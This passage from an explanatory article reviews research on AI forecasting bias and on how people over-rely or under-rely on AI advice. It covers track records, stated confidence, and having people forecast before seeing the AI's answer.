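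All three models overestimated the chance of Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is the better evidence that they share a fault. Averaging their forecasts would leave most of that bias in place. These models are old, but the seven newer ones that forecast the World Cup also gave very similar probabilities.

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), forecasts improved when three different models reviewed each other's work, but not when all three were the same model.

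Spiro also looked for signs that the models' bias had spread to people. He took 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and compared the community's forecasts before the launch with its forecasts in early 2023. The community had moved slightly towards the models' later forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But it had also moved towards the true outcomes, and once Spiro accounted for this, the models' remaining effect was not statistically significant. He estimated that the community closed 2% of the gap between its forecasts and the models', with a 95% interval from −3% to 7%.

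This is weak evidence that the bias did not spread. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. It also covered only the first months after ChatGPT's launch and a community of skilled forecasters, whose median forecast would hardly change if a few of them copied a chatbot.

A further comparison suggests that the bias may have come from people. Before ChatGPT launched, the Metaculus community most overestimated the chance of Yes on largely the same topics as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. The similarity disappeared after the launch. With only five topics, either result could be due to chance. If models do inherit common human biases, a person who asks one for a second opinion may often get an answer that repeats their own mistake.

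### Lower trust or better decisions?

A warning that makes people trust AI less can make their decisions worse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice. A useful remedy makes people reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting much more of the right advice.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and its advice was correct in more than two-thirds of those cases. They responded correctly to the advice about 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had always followed it. Showing more detailed advice and explanations raised that rate from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because participants followed the AI more often, and they were no better at spotting its mistakes.

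People can also trust themselves too much. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject good AI advice. It also cites a second study, in which people with better-calibrated self-confidence relied on AI more sensibly and got better results with it.

### Track records

The students in Jones and colleagues' study learned the correct answer after each conversation, so they could see how reliable the assistant was. When it had been right on the previous four questions, it persuaded 95% of them on the last one. It persuaded 80% when its record was mixed, and still persuaded 61% when all four answers had been wrong.

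The students' trust moved in the right direction, but the experiment could not show whether this improved their decisions. The researchers made the assistant right on about half of the last questions regardless of its record, so its past accuracy did not predict whether its final answer was right, although it usually would in real use.

Without feedback, the students did not learn which assistants to trust. A consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a consistently right one. Most users also lack feedback, because forecasts often take months to resolve. A published record of past forecasts could provide it, especially if the record shows how often events given each probability happened.

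In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly used only an AI's stated confidence to predict whether its answer was correct. They learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence, and even for an AI that was more accurate when its stated confidence was lower.

### Stated uncertainty

Steyvers and colleagues found that people are less confident in an answer when it includes phrases such as "I am not sure". When the strength of the wording matched the model's own confidence, people's ratings were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the effect was more than a general loss of trust. However, the researchers varied the wording at random and afterwards kept only the responses in which it happened to match, so no participant used a system that matched its wording to its confidence.

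Other results are less encouraging:

- In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters saw an AI's judgement together with its confidence. When the AI was wrong, their odds of being right were about 30% lower than those of raters without help. Adding the AI's evidence and reasoning did not prevent the harm.
- *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on it.
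- In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence was a weak predictor of whether people switched to its answer.

A confidence figure can help only if it is lower when the AI is wrong. If the AI is confidently wrong, showing its confidence gives people another reason to believe the wrong answer.

### Forecasting before seeing the AI's answer

There is little evidence for the common recommendation to ask people for their own forecast before they see the AI's. The executives all forecast Nvidia's price before they consulted ChatGPT, and their second forecasts still got worse. Jones and colleagues' students also answered first. Neither experiment included a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so answering first may have helped, but not enough.

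People may also defend their first forecast. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people who received AI advice in words changed their beliefs too little and responded differently depending on whether the advice confirmed what they already thought.

Making people think about the advice has better support. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2021 experiment in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to engage with an explanation before deciding. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made decisions more accurate. Working with a model may also be better than only reading its advice. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people who collaborated with AI improved by 16 to 24 percentage points, with gains even on problems the AI could not solve alone. In a separate dataset, people who only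 received AI advice gained nothing on the questions the AI got wrong.

Harford gives another reason for people to keep making forecasts. The process brings experts and decision-makers together to think about what might happen, and they lose that benefit if a machine simply supplies the number.

Writing down a forecast first also lets an organisation test how the AI affects its decisions. It can record each person's first forecast, the AI's forecast and the person's final one, then compare their Brier scores once the questions resolve. If the final forecasts are better than the first ones but worse than the AI's, people are gaining from the advice but would do better by following it more closely.
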